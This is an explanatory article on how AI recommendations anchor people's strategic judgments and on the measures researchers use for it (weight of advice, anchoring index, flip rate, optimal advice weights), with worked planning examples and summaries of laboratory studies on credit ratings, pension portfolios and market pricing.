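# How AI recommendations anchor strategic choices inside organizations, and how the effect is measured

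## What anchoring is and how it is measured

Anchoring occurs when a value or option that people see first influences their later judgment more than the information it carries justifies. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, often using numbers that carry no information. It now matters to organizations because many of them consult an AI system before making strategic choices. These are decisions that commit substantial resources or set direction, such as an investment, a pricing policy or an acquisition. People make them after seeing the system's recommendation, which may be an estimate, a ranking or a preferred option. Researchers need measures that separate the effect of the recommendation from everything else that goes into a decision, so that they can determine how far it moves people and whether firms with similar systems end up making similar choices.

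Suppose a planning team must forecast first-year demand for a new product, and the company will size its production line from the forecast. The team's planning software already shows 140,000 units in the demand field, which the team can keep or change. In *The Anchoring Effect in AI-Assisted Decisions*, a column for software designers, Yocco (2026) argues that when a field is prefilled, people judge whether the number is close enough instead of working one out from their own knowledge. Yocco uses invented prices as examples and offers no data, but psychologists have long studied the underlying effect in experiments.

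### The wheel experiment

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes the best-known demonstration of anchoring. Participants watched a wheel of fortune produce a number between 0 and 100. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who started from 10 and 45% among people who started from 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

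The starting number can also come from a person's own unfinished arithmetic. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from one to eight. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw the sequence written from 8 down to 1, and 512 among those who saw it written from 1 up to 8. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then extrapolated, but not nearly far enough.

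The same article notes that people overestimate the chance that a plan with many steps, such as launching a new product, will succeed, because they start from the likelihood of a single step and adjust downward too little. Seven steps that are each 90% likely all succeed only 48% of the time. People also set ranges too narrowly. When asked for limits that should contain the true value 98% of the time, they gave limits that missed about 30% of true values. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this partly to anchoring on one's own best estimate. If the planning team takes its best estimate from the software, it may well set too narrow a range around that figure too.

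Mussweiler, Englich and Strack review experiments with professionals who had realistic material in *Anchoring effect*. In one, estate agents valued a house from a ten-page booklet that included a listing price, for instance $65,900 in one version and $83,900 in another, and their valuations moved toward the price they saw. In another, trial judges with an average of more than 15 years' experience read the file of a rape case. Judges who considered a demand for 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than judges who considered a demand for 12 months, although they knew that the demand came from a computer science student playing the prosecutor. Inexperienced law students were influenced to a similar degree. The review also describes anchoring effects that lasted a week, and effects that persisted despite an explicit warning about the bias and its direction.

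### Why the first number pulls

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment. Suppose the planning team thinks that anything between 90,000 and 130,000 units is plausible. The software shows 140,000, which the team judges too high, so it moves down and stops at 130,000, the first figure it can accept. If the software had shown 80,000, the team would have moved up and stopped at 90,000. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring*, a 2018 paper, proposes that people also stop early because they avoid adjustments that seem extreme. Its experiments used an openly random number, the last digit of each participant's mobile phone number, to vary how extreme an adjustment looked.

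Mussweiler and colleagues object that this kind of adjustment explains only anchors that people reject. If the software shows a plausible figure such as 120,000, the team has no reason to adjust, but plausible anchors also shift estimates. They prefer to explain anchoring by selective recall. When the team considers whether demand could be 120,000, it recalls facts that fit that figure, such as a retailer's early interest or a rival's successful launch. Those facts then come to mind most easily when the team settles on its own estimate. In an experiment that tested this directly, participants judged whether the average German car cost more or less than either 40,000 or 20,000 marks, then had to recognize words on a screen as quickly as possible. They were faster with names such as Mercedes and BMW after the high anchor, and with names such as VW after the low one.

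A simpler possibility is that people read the number as a hint. Someone who asks whether demand will exceed 140,000 presumably has a reason for choosing that figure. This cannot explain the effect of the wheel, whose number was visibly random, but it probably explains part of the listing price's effect on the estate agents. It matters even more for AI forecasts, because companies buy forecasting software to get informative figures. Psychologists have also suggested that a recently seen number stays in mind, whatever it referred to. But Mussweiler and colleagues point out that a question about the height of the Brandenburg Gate shifts estimates of its height more than estimates of its width, which would not happen if the number merely stayed in mind.

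These accounts can be combined. Mussweiler and colleagues favor a version in which a hint, a fresh memory or a rough adjustment may determine the number a person starts from, and selective recall then produces most of the effect. In the planning team's case, the software has already supplied the starting number. A shift toward the system's figure can therefore combine a reasonable response to a hint with a distorted search of memory, and researchers can't tell the two apart from the final forecast alone.

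### Measuring the pull on an estimate

Most research on advice uses an experiment called the judge-advisor system. A participant, the judge, makes an estimate, receives an advisor's estimate and then gives a final answer. The advisor may be another person or an algorithm. If the planning software worked this way, the team would enter its own forecast before the system's figure appeared. Say it enters 100,000, sees 140,000 and settles on 130,000. The weight of advice is the share of the distance from first estimate to advice that the final estimate covers:

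(130 − 100) / (140 − 100) = 30 / 40 = 0.75

A weight of advice of 0 means that the team ignored the system, and 1 means that it adopted the system's figure. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 independent datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the description of the advisor suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. Some of the tasks resemble the planning team's. In three samples of students in the Netherlands who estimated coffee sales, the average weights were 0.51, 0.61 and 0.68.

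The average of two independent estimates is usually more accurate than either alone, so Bailey and colleagues treat a weight of about 0.5 as rational. They put the typical weight nearer 0.3. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, also found that people gave their own opinion more weight than the advisor's. Research on advice mostly finds that people adjust their estimates too little, whereas people in the wheel experiment adjusted theirs when they had no reason to. A weight of 0.75 shows how much the system influenced the team, but whether that was too much depends on how good the system's forecasts are.

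The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and it becomes erratic when the two are close. For example, a team that starts at 138,000, sees a recommendation of 140,000 and ends at 145,000 scores 3.5. Averages can also mislead. If five planners ignore the system and five copy it, the mean weight is 0.5, the same as if all ten had moved halfway toward the recommendation.

Calculating weight of advice requires a first estimate, and asking for one may change the outcome. Yocco recommends asking for that reason, arguing that people who have committed to a number are harder to pull away from it. Himmelstein and Budescu studied this question experimentally in *The Effect of Explicit Prior Judgment Elicitation on Belief Change*. The planning team with the prefilled field never wrote down its own forecast, so its weight of advice can't be calculated.

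Researchers can measure anchoring by comparing groups, using a method Jacowitz and Kahneman set out in 1995. A calibration group answers without any anchor, and the experimenters take a low and a high anchor from the spread of its answers. Jacowitz and Kahneman used the 15th and 85th percentiles. Other participants judge whether the true value is above or below one of the anchors, then estimate it. *What have I just done?* recounts one of the questions, about the length of the Mississippi. People asked whether the river was longer or shorter than 2,000 miles gave larger estimates than people asked the same about 70 miles.

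The anchoring index puts a number on such a gap. Suppose the company assigns its planners at random to see a forecast of either 80,000 or 160,000 units, and their median forecasts come out at 100,000 and 148,000. The index is the difference between the medians divided by the difference between the anchors:

(148 − 100) / (160 − 80) = 48 / 80 = 0.6

On the same scale, the wheel experiment scores 20/55, or about 0.36. The judges' score is close to that, since their sentences differed by almost 8 months when the demands differed by 22 months.

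The index equals the weight of advice if a planner's final forecast is (1 − *w*) × *e* + *w* × *a*, where *e* is the forecast the planner would have made unaided, *a* is the figure on the screen and *w* is the weight the planner gives that figure. Random assignment makes the unaided forecasts alike in the two groups, so they cancel out, and the difference between the groups' final forecasts is *w* times the distance between the anchors. For example, planners who would have forecast 130,000 unaided and who gave the figure on the screen a weight of 0.6 would produce the medians above.

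A calibration group can test the assumption that people give high and low figures the same weight. If planners without the software had a median forecast of 110,000, the low figure pulled the median down by 10,000 of a possible 30,000, or a third of the way. The high figure pulled it up by 38,000 of a possible 50,000, or about three quarters. The index would still be 0.6, which would hide how much more the high figure influenced these planners than the low one.

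### Measuring the pull on a choice

A shift in the forecast doesn't always change what the company does, so the effect on the company's choice has to be measured separately. Suppose the company builds a large production line if it expects demand to exceed 120,000 units and a small one otherwise. A recommendation that raises the forecast from 125,000 to 155,000 doesn't change which line it builds, but one that raises it from 119,000 to 121,000 leads it to build the large line instead of the small one.

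*Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* describes the judge-advisor design as one in which people can begin with either a number or a decision. Weight of advice can't be calculated for a choice between a national launch and a pilot in one region, because there is no numerical distance between the two options. Researchers can instead measure the agreement rate, which is how often people choose the option the system recommends. This rate can be high even when the recommendations have no influence. If nine teams in ten would have launched nationally anyway, and the system always recommends a national launch, agreement will be 90% even if nobody reads the recommendation.

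Low agreement is also hard to interpret. *Why This and Not That?* (2026) tested a dialogue agent that helps people reflect on a decision. Users picked the agent's default next step in 105 of 232 moments (45.3%). The default was not random and users had several options, so the figure cannot show how often they would have taken the same step unprompted.

Randomizing which option the AI favors solves the problem. Suppose 100 planning teams must choose between the same two defensible launch plans, and a coin flip decides which plan each team's AI favors.

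| | Chose national launch | Chose pilot |
|---|---|---|
| System leaned toward national launch (50 teams) | 40 | 10 |
| System leaned toward pilot (50 teams) | 15 | 35 |

The flip rate is the share of people who choose an option when the system leans toward it, minus the share who choose it when the system leans away. For the national launch, that is 80% minus 30%, or 50 percentage points. The agreement rate, the share of people whose choice matches the system's lean, is (40 + 35) / 100, or 75%.

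When each lean goes to half the teams, either figure gives the other. Write *p* for the share choosing the national launch when the system favors it and *q* for the share choosing it when the system favors the pilot. Half the teams agree at rate *p* and the other half at rate 1 − *q*, so:

agreement = ½*p* + ½(1 − *q*) = ½ + ½(*p* − *q*)

The flip rate, *p* − *q*, equals twice the agreement rate minus one. Agreement of 50% therefore means the system had no influence, and lower agreement means teams tended to go against it. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who's Aligned to Whom?* reports agreement of 86% and a flip rate of 72 points, consistent with this formula, for analysts working with the coding agent Claude Code.

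The shortcut fails when the system leans one way more often than the other. If it favors a national launch for 80 of 100 teams, and all 100 launch nationally regardless, agreement is 80%. The formula then gives a flip rate of 60 points, although the true rate is zero. The direct subtraction still gives the right answer, as long as the leans were randomly assigned to teams.

### Measuring what the team considers

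A recommendation can also influence a decision earlier, by narrowing the consideration set, the options a team weighs before choosing. The company could also license the product to a partner or wait a year. If the software ranks only the national launch and the pilot, the team may choose independently between those two, giving a flip rate of zero, but never discuss the other options. Yocco lists this narrowing as a common pattern in AI software, along with prefilled fields and recommendations that appear before the user has looked at the data.

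Detecting an effect on which options teams consider requires a record of the options they raised before deciding. Suppose 12 of 20 teams working without the software list licensing as a possibility, but only 4 of 20 teams using it do. Neither the forecasts nor the final choices would reveal this drop from 60% to 20%. The software can also influence exploration without narrowing it. In *Why This and Not That?*, fewer than half the choices matched the agent's default, but the agent's observations still influenced whether users broadened their exploration, though the direction of that influence varied.

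### Measuring variety across teams and firms

The measures so far describe what happens to people who see a recommendation. Homogenization, a fall in the variety of choices across people, teams or firms, is visible only when many of them are compared. One simple measure is the effective number of options, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of firms choosing each option. If 20 firms spread evenly over four launch strategies, each share is 0.25, the squares add up to 0.25 and the effective number is 4. If 14 firms choose one strategy and two choose each of the others, the squares add up to 0.52 and the effective number is about 1.9. All four strategies are still in use, but the market has slightly less variety than if firms were split evenly between two.

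An experiment that randomizes the system's lean can understate how much variety is lost when every team's system leans the same way. Of the 100 planning teams, 55 launched nationally and 45 ran a pilot, an effective number of 1.98 out of a possible 2. The system swayed many teams, but in opposite directions, so the effective number stayed high. Had all 100 used a system that favored the national launch, and responded as the first 50 did, 80 would have launched nationally and the effective number would have been 1.47. The loss of variety depends on how strongly teams respond, which the flip rate measures, and on whether their systems lean the same way.

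Numerical forecasts converge by similar arithmetic. Suppose three firms that would have forecast 80,000, 100,000 and 120,000 units all see the same figure of 140,000 and give it a weight of 0.75. Their final forecasts are 125,000, 130,000 and 135,000. The range shrinks from 40,000 to 10,000, and any error in the shared figure affects all three forecasts. Convergence alone does not establish anchoring, since firms that learn the same true fact will also converge.

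When people produce texts or designs instead of choosing from a fixed set of options, researchers measure how similar the results are. Ju and Aral (2025) randomly assigned 2,234 people to work in a pair with either another person or an AI agent. The pairs produced 11,024 advertisements for a think tank. The human-AI pairs made 50% more advertisements per worker than the all-human pairs, and their advertisements were more similar to one another.

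## When following a recommendation is sound and when it is anchoring

The planning team that moved from 100,000 units to 130,000 after seeing the system's figure of 140,000 may have made a sensible correction, or it may have anchored. The move was justified if it went no further than the system's accuracy warranted. Anchoring is any movement beyond that point, so measuring it requires some idea of how far the team should have moved. A team defers if it accepts the system's figure without working out its own, perhaps questioning it only when it looks plainly wrong. Deference can also be justified if the system is much more accurate than the team.

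### The weight that minimizes error

The right distance depends on how accurate the team and the system are, and on how far they make the same mistakes. Write *h* for the team's typical error, *a* for the system's, and *r* for the correlation between their errors, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall together exactly. The typical error here is the root mean square: square the errors, average them and take the square root. Assume that neither the team nor the system forecasts too high or too low on average. If the team gives the system's figure a weight of *w* and its own forecast a weight of 1 − *w*, the average squared error of the final forecast is:

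(1 − *w*)²*h*² + *w*²*a*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*rha*

At the minimum, a small change in *w* makes no difference, so the derivative is zero:

−2(1 − *w*)*h*² + 2*wa*² + 2(1 − 2*w*)*rha* = 0

Solving for *w* gives the best weight:

*w* = (*h*² − *rha*) / (*h*² + *a*² − 2*rha*)

Suppose the team is typically off by 20,000 units and the system by 10,000. In thousands, *h* = 20 and *a* = 10. The best weight for unrelated errors, and then for a correlation of 0.5, is:

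*r* = 0: *w* = 400 / (400 + 100) = 0.8

*r* = 0.5: *w* = (400 − 100) / (400 + 100 − 200) = 1.0

If the two forecasts' errors are unrelated, the team should move four fifths of the way, to 132,000. Its own forecast is less accurate than the system's but still helps cancel some of the system's errors. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the team's forecast adds nothing, and the team should adopt 140,000. Some correlation is likely if the team and the system work from the same sales history.

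A researcher therefore can't tell from a weight of 0.8 alone whether the team anchored. That weight is right in the first case and too low in the second. It would be too high if the team were as accurate as the system and the two made unrelated errors, because the best weight would then be 0.5, the benchmark that Bailey and colleagues used. Even then, the team would do better with a weight of 0.8 than by ignoring the system. If both were typically off by 20,000 units, a weight of 0.8 would cut the team's error to about 16,500, and a weight of 0.5 would cut it to about 14,100.

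The best weight to give a recommendation also differs from person to person, so the same rate of following can be too low for some people and too high for others. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked volunteers to judge whether blood vessels in video clips were flowing or stalled, first alone and then with recommendations from simulated AI models. Novices improved but stayed less accurate than the AI. Highly skilled users could generally tell when to follow it. Results varied most among people about as accurate as the AI, with the recommendations sometimes helping them and sometimes hurting them.

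### An early model of anchoring on AI

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, tried to describe anchoring on AI mathematically. Their model covers predictions with two possible answers and builds on Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a belief in light of evidence. A rational person multiplies three ratios: how strongly the facts of the case favor one answer over the other, how strongly the AI's prediction favors it, and how likely it seemed beforehand. A biased person gives some of these too much or too little weight, which the model represents with exponents:

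final odds = (facts)ᵅ × (AI's prediction)ᵝ × (prior odds)ᵞ

For a rational person, all three exponents equal 1. Anchoring means β is greater than 1, so the AI's prediction counts for more than it should. Confirmation bias, the tendency to stick to an existing belief, means γ is greater than 1.

For example, suppose someone is predicting whether a student will pass a class. Both outcomes seemed equally likely at first, and the student's record favors a pass by 8 to 1. An AI that is right 85% of the time predicts a fail, which favors failing by 0.85 / 0.15, or about 5.7 to 1. A rational person still predicts a pass, at odds of 8 / 5.7, or 1.4 to 1. Someone with a β of 1.5 treats the AI's prediction as favoring a fail by 13.5 to 1, which outweighs the student's record, and so predicts a fail.

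Researchers can't observe β directly, so Rastogi and colleagues measured how often people agreed with the AI. In the model, agreement becomes more likely as β rises. They add that agreement should be measured in cases where people have reason to disagree.

They also theorized that people anchor because thinking takes time, so people may reasonably stop adjusting before they reach the best answer. If so, more time should reduce anchoring. To test this, they recruited 47 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to predict whether students would pass or fail. Participants saw ten facts about each student, such as absences and past failures. The AI was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model.

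Participants first practiced on 15 students, learning the right answer and the AI's prediction after each one. The researchers told them that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice cases that matched that figure. On the full test set, it was only 66.5% accurate. Participants then judged 36 more students with the AI's prediction in view, in blocks that allowed 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student. In eight of these cases, the researchers reversed a correct prediction to see whether people would notice the error. The predictions in this part were right only 58.3% of the time.

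Participants rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. The estimated effect was about one percentage point per extra second, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8 points. Participants disagreed with the other predictions only about 10% of the time, however long they had.

A second experiment, with 479 people, tested whether giving people more time when the AI was less sure would improve results. The researchers trained a weaker AI on seven facts per student, while participants saw ten, so people had information the AI lacked. One group worked without the AI and had 25 seconds per student. The other four groups saw the AI's predictions. The first of these had 17.5 seconds for every student, and the second had either 10 or 25 seconds at random. The third had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 when it was high. The fourth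 had the same schedule and also saw whether the AI's confidence was low or high.

| Group | Accuracy on all cases | Accuracy when the AI was wrong and had low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Worked alone | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, constant time | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, random time | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, time based on confidence | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| AI, time based on confidence, confidence shown | 61.9% | 43.8% |

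The AI alone scored 60%. Giving people extra time on the AI's low-confidence predictions had little effect by itself. People resisted the wrong ones more often when they also saw the confidence label, but no group saw the label without getting the extra time, so the label's separate effect is unknown. Overall accuracy was almost the same in every group.

### Anchoring or deference?

Collins (2025), in the blog post *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, argues that these experiments don't establish anchoring because they record only whether people disagreed with the AI. The results would look the same whether people started from the AI's answer and adjusted too little or followed the AI unless they had a clear reason not to. Participants also had good reason to follow the AI, because the researchers had told them it was 85% accurate and the practice cases had confirmed this. Collins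 doesn't think it's fair to call people biased for believing information that was designed to mislead them.

The first point follows from Rastogi and colleagues' model. In the example above, a person with a β of 1.5 who believes the AI is 85% accurate treats its prediction as evidence of 13.5 to 1. A rational person who believes the AI is 93% accurate gives the prediction almost the same weight. Researchers therefore can't tell from agreement rates alone whether someone gives the AI's prediction too much weight or overestimates its accuracy.

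Varying the time limit doesn't distinguish anchoring from sound deference. People who defer to the AI unless they see a clear reason not to are also more likely to find such a reason in 25 seconds than in 10. The first experiment had no group working without the AI, so it can't show how much the extra time would have improved unaided predictions about the same students.

The second experiment did have such a group, and the AI's predictions changed many answers. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, people who worked alone for 25 seconds were right 61.8% of the time, while people who saw its prediction and had the same 25 seconds were right 37.5% of the time. This shows that the AI influenced people, but not necessarily that it anchored them. People who are right about 62% of the time alone and believe their advisor is right 85% of the time should usually follow the advisor. The participants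 relied on the AI too much given its actual accuracy of 60%, but perhaps not given the accuracy they had reason to expect.

Collins also notes that whatever made people follow wrong advice less often made them follow right advice less often too. The accuracy figures largely support this. The AI was wrong with low confidence in about a quarter of the test cases. In those cases, the group that saw confidence labels was 7.4 points more accurate than the constant-time group, enough to raise its overall accuracy by about 1.9 points. Its overall accuracy was only 0.4 points higher, so additional mistakes in other cases canceled most of the gain.

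Collins also makes the broader claim that people usually move too little toward algorithms' recommendations. The post cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which found that people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. Collins also reanalyzed data from a forecasting experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018). Participants who could change ten of a model's forecasts as they liked made them less accurate, and those who could adjust forecasts by up to ten points made them no better on average. This evidence supports the claim only for tasks where the algorithm is better than the person.

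People who move too little toward a recommendation can also be anchoring, in this case on their own first estimate. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists this among the reasons why people give advice too little weight. For example, a team that writes down 100,000 before it sees the system's 140,000 may anchor on its own number. Collins's objection therefore holds for what Rastogi and colleagues measured, but it doesn't rule out anchoring on AI.

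### Designs that can separate them

The clearest test of anchoring uses a number that people know is uninformative. Suppose a company tells its planners that the number in the demand field is a random placeholder. They can't learn from it and have no reason to defer to it, so if their estimates still move toward it, the shift is anchoring. The wheel-of-fortune experiment used this design. But the forecasts companies use aren't random, so the size of the effect may not carry over to forecasts that planners trust.

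Researchers can instead randomize a recommendation that people take seriously, which shows how much it changes their choices but not why. Herdagdelen and colleagues, who randomized which option Claude Code favored, leave open whether analysts were persuaded or simply went along.

If a coin flip decides which option the system recommends, telling half the participants about it helps separate anchoring from trust in the system's judgment. Suppose the recommendation shifts choices by 50 percentage points among planning teams that think the system chose on merit, and by 15 points among teams that know about the coin. Trust can't explain the 15 points, but it probably explains most of the other 35. This works best when the system gives no arguments for its recommendation, because arguments may persuade even a team that knows about the coin.

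Another approach is to control how accurate the advice is and let people learn this from feedback. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, had 89 people estimate the share of blue and orange pixels in a display. The experiment used the judge-advisor system with a computer as the advisor, and participants saw the right answer after each revised estimate. The recommendations were accurate at first, then much less accurate, then accurate again. The computer's errors were random, so they were unrelated to the participants' errors, and *r* is about 0. Researchers can therefore calculate the best weight from the average errors and compare it with the measured weight.

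| Phase | Person's own error (points) | Computer's error (points) | Best weight | Measured weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate advice | 3.06 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| Inaccurate advice | 2.91 | 5.00 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Accurate advice again | 2.75 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.46 |

The best weights are approximate because Love and colleagues report average absolute errors instead of root mean squares. People gave bad advice less weight than good advice, so they weren't merely anchoring on whatever number appeared. But they gave good advice far too little weight. In the first phase, their revised estimates were off by 1.58 points on average, about twice the error they would have had by copying the computer. They gave bad advice slightly too much weight, but this is weak evidence of anchoring because they needed time to notice that the advice had become worse. On the first trial after the change, before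 any feedback, the average weight was still 0.50.

Numerical answers also partly address Collins's objection, because they distinguish people who copy the advice from people who move partway toward it. Love and colleagues had enough trials to analyze each person separately instead of relying on the average weight. They compared models in which people gave distant advice the same weight as nearby advice, more weight, or less. For 77 of the 89 participants, the constant-weight model fit best in at least one of the two phases with accurate advice.

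Comparing a decision with an ideal is harder when people choose between options. Researchers often define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) explains. By these definitions, someone who always follows an AI that is right 85% of the time over-relies in 15% of cases, even if they have no way to spot the errors.

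Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, propose a different benchmark, an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely the AI and the person are to be right in each case. They first record what people would choose alone, then count how often they follow the AI when it disagrees with them, and compare the results with those of the ideal decision-maker. This measures separately how much people lose by following the AI too often or too rarely and how much they lose by following it in the wrong cases.

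Suppose a team and its system disagree about 100 products, and the system is right about 60 of them. A team that follows the system on exactly those 60 makes 100 correct choices. A team that follows it equally often, but on 60 products picked at random, makes only about 52 correct choices, because it rightly follows the system on about 36 products and rightly rejects its recommendation on about 16.

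Guo and colleagues applied the method to an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with AI help. Participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this hurt their performance only slightly. Following it on the wrong questions hurt their performance much more. Showing participants when the AI was likely to be wrong would therefore have helped them more than getting them to trust it less.

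### When there is no right answer

All these accuracy benchmarks need cases with known answers, and few strategic choices provide them. A company may launch only a handful of comparable products in a decade. Suppose its planning software was typically off by 10,000 units over eight past launches, and the company knows that its own typical error is 20,000 units and that the two sets of errors are unrelated. If the software's errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, a 95% confidence interval for its true typical error runs from about 6,800 to 19,200 units. The best weight for the software's forecast could be anywhere from 0.52 to 0.90, so eight launches aren't enough to tell whether a team that gives it a weight of 0.8 is anchoring. In practice, the company would also have to estimate its own error and the correlation, which would widen the range.

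A demand forecast can be checked against the sales figures once they come in. But when a company chooses between a national launch and a regional pilot, it sees only the result of the option it picked. If the national launch fails, managers can't know whether the pilot would have done better, or whether the plan was sound and the sales team carried it out badly. By the time the result is clear, the market may also have changed, and the company may have replaced the software that made the recommendation.

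Some choices have no single right answer, even in principle. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) notes that experts often face several reasonable options, and that the choice among them depends on the expert's experience and values. One board may accept a risk of heavy losses for a chance to lead the market, while another prefers a slower launch that can't ruin the company. Neither has made an error, so the formula's *h* and *a* are undefined. Randomizing the system's recommendation would still show how often it changes such a board's choice, but not whether the board chose worse as a result.

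## Laboratory experiments on advice from AI

Laboratory researchers control what a recommendation contains and when it appears, so they can trace a change in someone's decision to the advice. In an early experiment close to business practice, Ni, Arnott and Gao (2019, *The anchoring effect in business intelligence supported decision-making*) had participants make a forecast with business-intelligence software, which companies use to search and chart their own data. The experiment included two anchors with the same value, one spurious and one plausible. Using the software reduced the effect of the spurious anchor but not of the plausible one.

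Data may help people dismiss an irrelevant number. But a forecast on a planning screen looks like evidence, so more charts might not stop the system's figure from anchoring a planning team. People may also have had good reason to treat the plausible number as a hint, as with the estate agents' listing prices.

### Credit ratings and pension portfolios

In two experiments from 2022, people saw the AI's figure only after they had worked out their own. In *When Can AI Reduce Individuals' Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?*, Lee, Woo and colleagues asked business students in South Korea to rate the credit of 30 companies on a 20-category scale, ten in each of three sessions over about two months. For each company, the students saw facts such as total assets and annual sales, entered a rating, and then saw a rating from a machine-learning model that used the same facts. The model was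 typically off by 2.5 categories but was more accurate than the students. Students could revise a rating only if they first agreed to accept the model's advice.

The first experiment had 122 participants. The second had 135, who also saw each company's rating from the previous year before they entered their own. Participants accepted the advice for 36% of ratings in the first experiment and 30% in the second. Each extra category of distance between the advice and a participant's own rating raised the chance of acceptance by about 7 percentage points in the first experiment and 5 in the second.

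When participants' first ratings were further from the model's, those who accepted the advice moved a smaller share of the way toward it. Lee and colleagues conclude that first estimates remain strong anchors, but this effect is small. Five extra categories of distance lowered the share by about 1 percentage point in the first experiment and 7 in the second. The acceptance rate is better evidence for their conclusion, because participants left about two thirds of their ratings unchanged even though the model performed better than they did. Final ratings were more accurate when participants had moved further toward the model's. But participants chose when to move, so the experiments can't show how much more accurate they would have been if they had accepted more advice.

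Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, tested whether people follow advice from language models on a choice with no single right answer. They asked 400 South Korean employees who choose their own workplace pension investments to divide a hypothetical balance among eleven products. The employees then saw a portfolio from an unnamed AI system and could revise their own. A random half saw an aggressive portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo, and the other half a conservative one from GPT-4o. Both were leading models when the experiment took place in spring 2024, and both generated their portfolios from the same product table.

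The two groups' final portfolios differed by 37% of the distance between the recommendations (95% confidence interval 30% to 43%). This figure is an anchoring index extended to eleven numbers, with averages instead of medians. Employees who saw one model's aggressive portfolio put almost 14 percentage points more of their money into high-risk products than those who saw the other model's conservative one. Their expected annual return was 1.2 points higher and its volatility 2.1 points higher, with no detectable difference in return per unit of risk.

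About a fifth of the employees kept their original portfolio, and those who revised theirs moved about halfway toward the recommendation on average. Afterward, 27% believed that their original portfolio offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the AI's, which was true for only 3%. Those who mistakenly believed this moved about 14% of the way toward the recommendation, compared with 26% for everyone else. Overconfidence may have made them resist the advice, or they may have adopted the belief to justify a choice they had already made.

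AI advice doesn't always change the average choice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants decide on a donation after talking to an AI chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. Participants rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, but donations didn't differ between the groups. This comparison could miss an influence that raised some donations and lowered others. Choi and colleagues avoided that problem by randomizing the direction of the advice.

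### Prices and output in a competitive market

A company that sets a price also has to consider rivals, who may be using similar software. *Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues, 2025) studied this with two games. In the first, 107 people in the UK played ten rounds as sellers. In each round they were in new groups of three, and each seller chose a price from 10 to 100. The seller with the lowest price earned that amount and the other two earned nothing, so sellers gain by undercutting one another until the price reaches 10.

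Some sellers had no advice. The others saw a recommended price they believed came from an algorithm trained on past data. It was actually a random number that averaged 55, far above the competitive price. Each seller in one group received a different number, while in another group all three rivals saw the same number and knew it was shared.

Sellers with individual recommendations started at a price of about 37, compared with 31 for sellers without advice. The difference was a little over a quarter of the gap between 31 and 55, and was significant only in a one-sided test. Shared recommendations didn't raise starting prices, possibly because every seller knew exactly what price to undercut.

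Prices then fell in both groups with advice, leveling off near 20 with individual recommendations and 17 with shared ones. Without advice, prices stayed in the low 30s, mainly because a few players kept setting very high prices to signal that they wanted to cooperate. Advice to set higher prices thus raised them only briefly.

The recommendations still had some effect in later rounds. Sellers with individual recommendations priced above the recommendation only 3.6% of the time, compared with 10.8% when the researchers shuffled the recommendations across rounds to simulate sellers who ignored them. Rebholz and colleagues describe the advice as a soft upper bound on prices.

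In the second game, 129 people played firms in fixed groups of three, choosing how much to produce in each of 25 rounds. The more a group produced, the lower the price. Firms that each pursue their own profit should settle at 24.75 units apiece, but the three would earn the most together if each produced 16.5. From the second round on, an algorithm calculated each firm's most profitable response to its rivals' previous output. Some participants saw this figure with a little random noise, and others saw the average for all three firms. A third set saw their own figure minus 8.25 units, which steered them toward limiting output together. The table shows where the fitted trends ended.

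| Recommendation | Output per firm in the last round | Profit per firm in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 28 | about 430 |
| Individual, unbiased | about 25 | about 600 |
| Shared, unbiased | about 27 | about 450 |
| Individual, biased downward | about 21 | about 700 |

Firms produced the least and earned the highest profits when the advice was biased. If all three firms produce 21 units, the price is 37, compared with about 26 if each produces 24.75. Buyers would pay the higher price even though the firms never communicated.

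One explanation for the two results is that people learn to ignore biased advice when following it loses money, but keep following it when it is profitable. This is a conjecture, because the games also differed in other ways, such as whether rivals stayed the same. The second game also does not show that anyone anchored, since the firms earned more with the biased advice and following it may have been a sound business decision.

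### Confidence after conflicting advice

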